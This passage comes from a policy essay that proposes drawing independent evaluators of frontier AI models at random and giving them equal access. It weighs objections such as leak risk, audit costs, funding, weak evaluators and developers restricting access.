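2. An independent body draws the evaluators at random from those qualified to study the risk in question.
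3. Evaluators studying the same risk get the same versions, records and computing power from the same day, and the developer passes on any accidental extra information within 24 hours.
4. All of them sign the same confidentiality agreement, which lets the developer remove secrets but not unfavourable conclusions, and the published report marks every removal.
5. A developer that objects to an evaluator gives its reasons to a mediator, who decides before the tests start.

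In the example, D might still miss the next model, but the developer's opinion of its last report would not affect its chances.

### Objections to the rule

More evaluators mean more chances for somebody to leak or steal something. If each had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking an important secret, the risk of a leak would be about 3% with three evaluators and about 18% with twenty. This is a good argument against admitting every accredited evaluator, but a much weaker one against a draw, which would admit three, the same number the developer chose to admit.

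However, the three might be less careful than the ones the developer would have picked. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with different people seeing different secrets. They also want test environments that stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. The technology for protecting both sides is still immature. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Export controls may also keep some foreign evaluators from seeing certain information, so treatment could not be completely equal.

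Cost is another reason to limit the number of audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, three audits would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, and twenty would cost $6 million to $12 million. A ten-day test should be cheaper, though a deeper audit could cost $1 million or more. The largest developers can afford this but a start-up might not be able to, so the rule should cover only the companies with the most capable models.

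It also matters who pays the evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and the independent body paid evaluators from it, evaluators would not have to bill the companies they test. The fund would need permanent income, because the Global Settlement's independent research lost its funding after five years.

A guaranteed place could attract weak evaluators, and a developer might advertise their failure to find a problem as proof of safety. Accreditation would keep some of them out, but someone has to check the accredited evaluators' later work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Because that body could exclude critics as effectively as a developer can, it should judge whether an evaluator's methods were sound, not whether its conclusions were popular, and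 it should hear appeals.

The most serious objection is that developers may offer less to everyone. Some companies responded to Regulation FD by telling analysts less, and a developer required to share everything equally might give three strangers only what the law required. The rule's minimum limits the damage. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. If the developer in the example withheld the version without safeguards, A could report that the company had not shown the model to be safe, rather than reporting that it had found no problem.

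Some evaluators now get more access than any law would probably guarantee, including long stays inside a company. If developers had to offer the same to everyone in the draw, they would probably stop offering it. The rule could therefore cover only the minimum access and let developers give more to whomever they liked. But developers could then withdraw the extra access from a critic, much as companies under Regulation FD can still choose which analysts meet their executives. The rule could at least require developers to publish who received extra access and which requests they refused, so that outsiders could check whether critics were losing it.
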